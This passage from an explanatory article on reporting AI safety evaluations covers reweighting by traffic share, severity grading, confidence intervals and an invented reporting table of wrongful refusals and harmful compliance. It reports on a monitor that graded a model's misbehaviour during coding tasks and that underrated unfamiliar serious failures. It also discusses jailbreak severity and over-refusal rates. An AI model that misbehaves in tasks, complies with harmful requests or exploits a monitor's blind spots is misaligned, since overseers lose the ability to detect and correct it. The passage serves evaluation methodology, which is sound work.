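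If neither model leads in every category, the outcome depends on how far the weights move. Write δₖ for one model's lead over the other in category k. Changing the weights from w to v changes the overall lead by

Σ (vₖ − wₖ)δₖ,

which, by the earlier bound, is at most the misplaced share times the difference between the largest and smallest δ. The order is safe if this limit is smaller than the original lead.

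Hait describes the three weightings as deliberately similar and not as evidence about large changes in use. If the third started from equal weights, doubling the weight of 23 subjects raised their combined share from 40% to 57.5%, a shift of about 17% of the total weight. Llama's largest and smallest leads differ by 31.3 points, so that shift could have changed its overall lead by at most 5.4 points. The lead changed by 0.7 points.

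Reweighting a safety test usually changes the weights much more. In the invented example, going from the test mix to the request mix moves 70% of the weight. Among harmful requests alone, it moves 30%, which could change the gap between models X and Y by 5.1 points. That is more than their 4.8-point gap on the test, and the order did reverse. Hait's result is therefore reassuring only when one model leads in nearly every category or the weights barely change. It also concerns accuracy, and accuracy on MMLU's ordinary knowledge questions may vary less between models than responses to unusual harmful requests do.

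### Why severity needs separate figures

Traffic shares measure how often requests occur, not how much harm a bad answer does. A model that writes ten insulting jokes and one that gives ten people working instructions for a weapon can have the same harmful compliance rate. Weighting by frequency can make a dangerous failure less visible, because dangerous requests tend to be rare.

A single pass-or-fail label has the same limitation within one category. In one conversation about illegal drugs, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately conservative and flagged many responses for procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use. In a pooled failure rate, each of these responses counts as much as a full set of instructions for making a weapon.

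OpenAI reported misbehaviour by severity in one test of GPT-5.5 before its release. It replayed internal coding tasks, and a monitor graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. The rate at level 3 was 0.01% for both models, and neither reached level 4. A pooled rate would have made GPT-5.5 look worse without showing that the difference was in minor faults.

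Severity grades can also be wrong. OpenAI's monitor gave level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time on 21 real transcripts that people had placed at level 3, but only 69% of the time on 63 borderline transcripts. OpenAI also removed the description of each known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to test it on unfamiliar kinds. The monitor still graded 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. A new kind of serious failure could therefore appear in the table as a moderate one.

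Some readers will want severity and frequency in one number. If sₖ is the average severity score of harmful answers in category k, the severity-weighted sum is

Σ wₖpₖsₖ.

Suppose reviewers read the 118 harmful answers from the invented test. They judge 16 minor and 2 serious in C, and 60 minor and 40 serious in D. The table shows the results after applying the traffic shares, using two scoring scales that both give a minor answer one point.

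| Harmful answers per 100,000 requests (invented example) | From C | From D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 12 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Serious | 1.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Severity-weighted sum, serious answer = 10 points | 27 | 57.5 | 84.5 |
| Severity-weighted sum, serious answer = 100 points | 162 | 507.5 | 669.5 |

Category D accounts for 48% of harmful answers by frequency, but for 68% of the severity-weighted sum on the first scale and 76% on the second. Traffic data cannot show which scale is right, because the severity points express a judgement about harm. The frequency total is a forecast that the developer can check against deployment. If the two totals were combined in one figure, readers could not tell whether a change came from the model, the traffic or the scale, so the severity-weighted sum belongs on its own line with its scale stated.

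Very large severity scores also make the sum depend on the size of the test. Suppose one request in 100,000 asks for help with a weapon of mass destruction, and the model passes all 300 test prompts of this kind. By the rule of three, its failure rate could be as high as 1%, or 0.01 harmful answers per 100,000 requests. At 10,000 points per harmful answer, this upper limit would add 100 points, more than the sum of 84.5 on the first scale. For dangers like these, it is better to report the numbers of prompts and failures and the upper limit separately.

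Anthropic breaks the severity of a jailbreak into several questions: how much the technique adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A single score would hide the difference between a technique that is widely known but nearly useless and one that is powerful but hard to find.

### A filled-in reporting table

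Readers can recalculate the weighted rates for the invented model from the first table below. The shares come from human labels on 10,000 user messages drawn at random from an invented month of logs. The intervals for the rates use the Wilson method.

| Category and rule (invented example) | Error counted | Prompts (n) | Failures | Rate (95% interval) | Share of requests (log sample, September 2026) | Contribution per 100,000 requests |
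|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmless, with no risky wording or subject | Wrongful refusal | 500 | 1 | 0.2% (0.04–1.1%) | 95% (9,500 messages) | 190 |
| B: harmless, but with risky wording or subject | Wrongful refusal | 500 | 40 | 8% (5.9–10.7%) | 4.5% (450 messages) | 360 |
| C: asks for help that the policy forbids | Harmful compliance | 600 | 18 | 3% (1.9–4.7%) | 0.45% (45 messages) | 13.5 |
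| D: as C, with an attempt to get round the rules; takes priority over C | Harmful compliance | 400 | 100 | 25% (21.0–29.5%) | 0.05% (5 messages) | 12.5 |

The second table gives the weighted totals. The alternative shares fall within the plausible ranges used earlier: 93% to 97% for A, 3% to 6.5% for B, 0.3% to 0.7% for C and 0.02% to 0.15% for D. Each set of shares adds up to 100%.

| Outcome (invented example) | Unweighted rate in the test | Weighted figure per 100,000 requests | 95% interval | Range under alternative shares |
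|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | 4.1% of harmless prompts | 550 | 350 to 1,250 | 430 to 710 |
| Harmful compliance | 11.8% of harmful prompts | 26 | 16 to 44 | 14 to 58.5 |

As a share of harmful requests alone, harmful compliance is 5.2%, with a range of 3.6% to 10.3% under the same alternative shares.

A short note with the tables should give the model version and product, whether filters were on, a description of the grader and its measured error rates, and when the developer fixed the categories and weights. If many prompts are variants of the same template, the note should also give the number of templates, because the intervals above assume independent prompts.

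The last two columns also show which extra data would help most. For wrongful refusals, it is more ordinary test requests, because the interval is wider than the range. For harmful compliance, it is more labelled traffic, because the range is wider.
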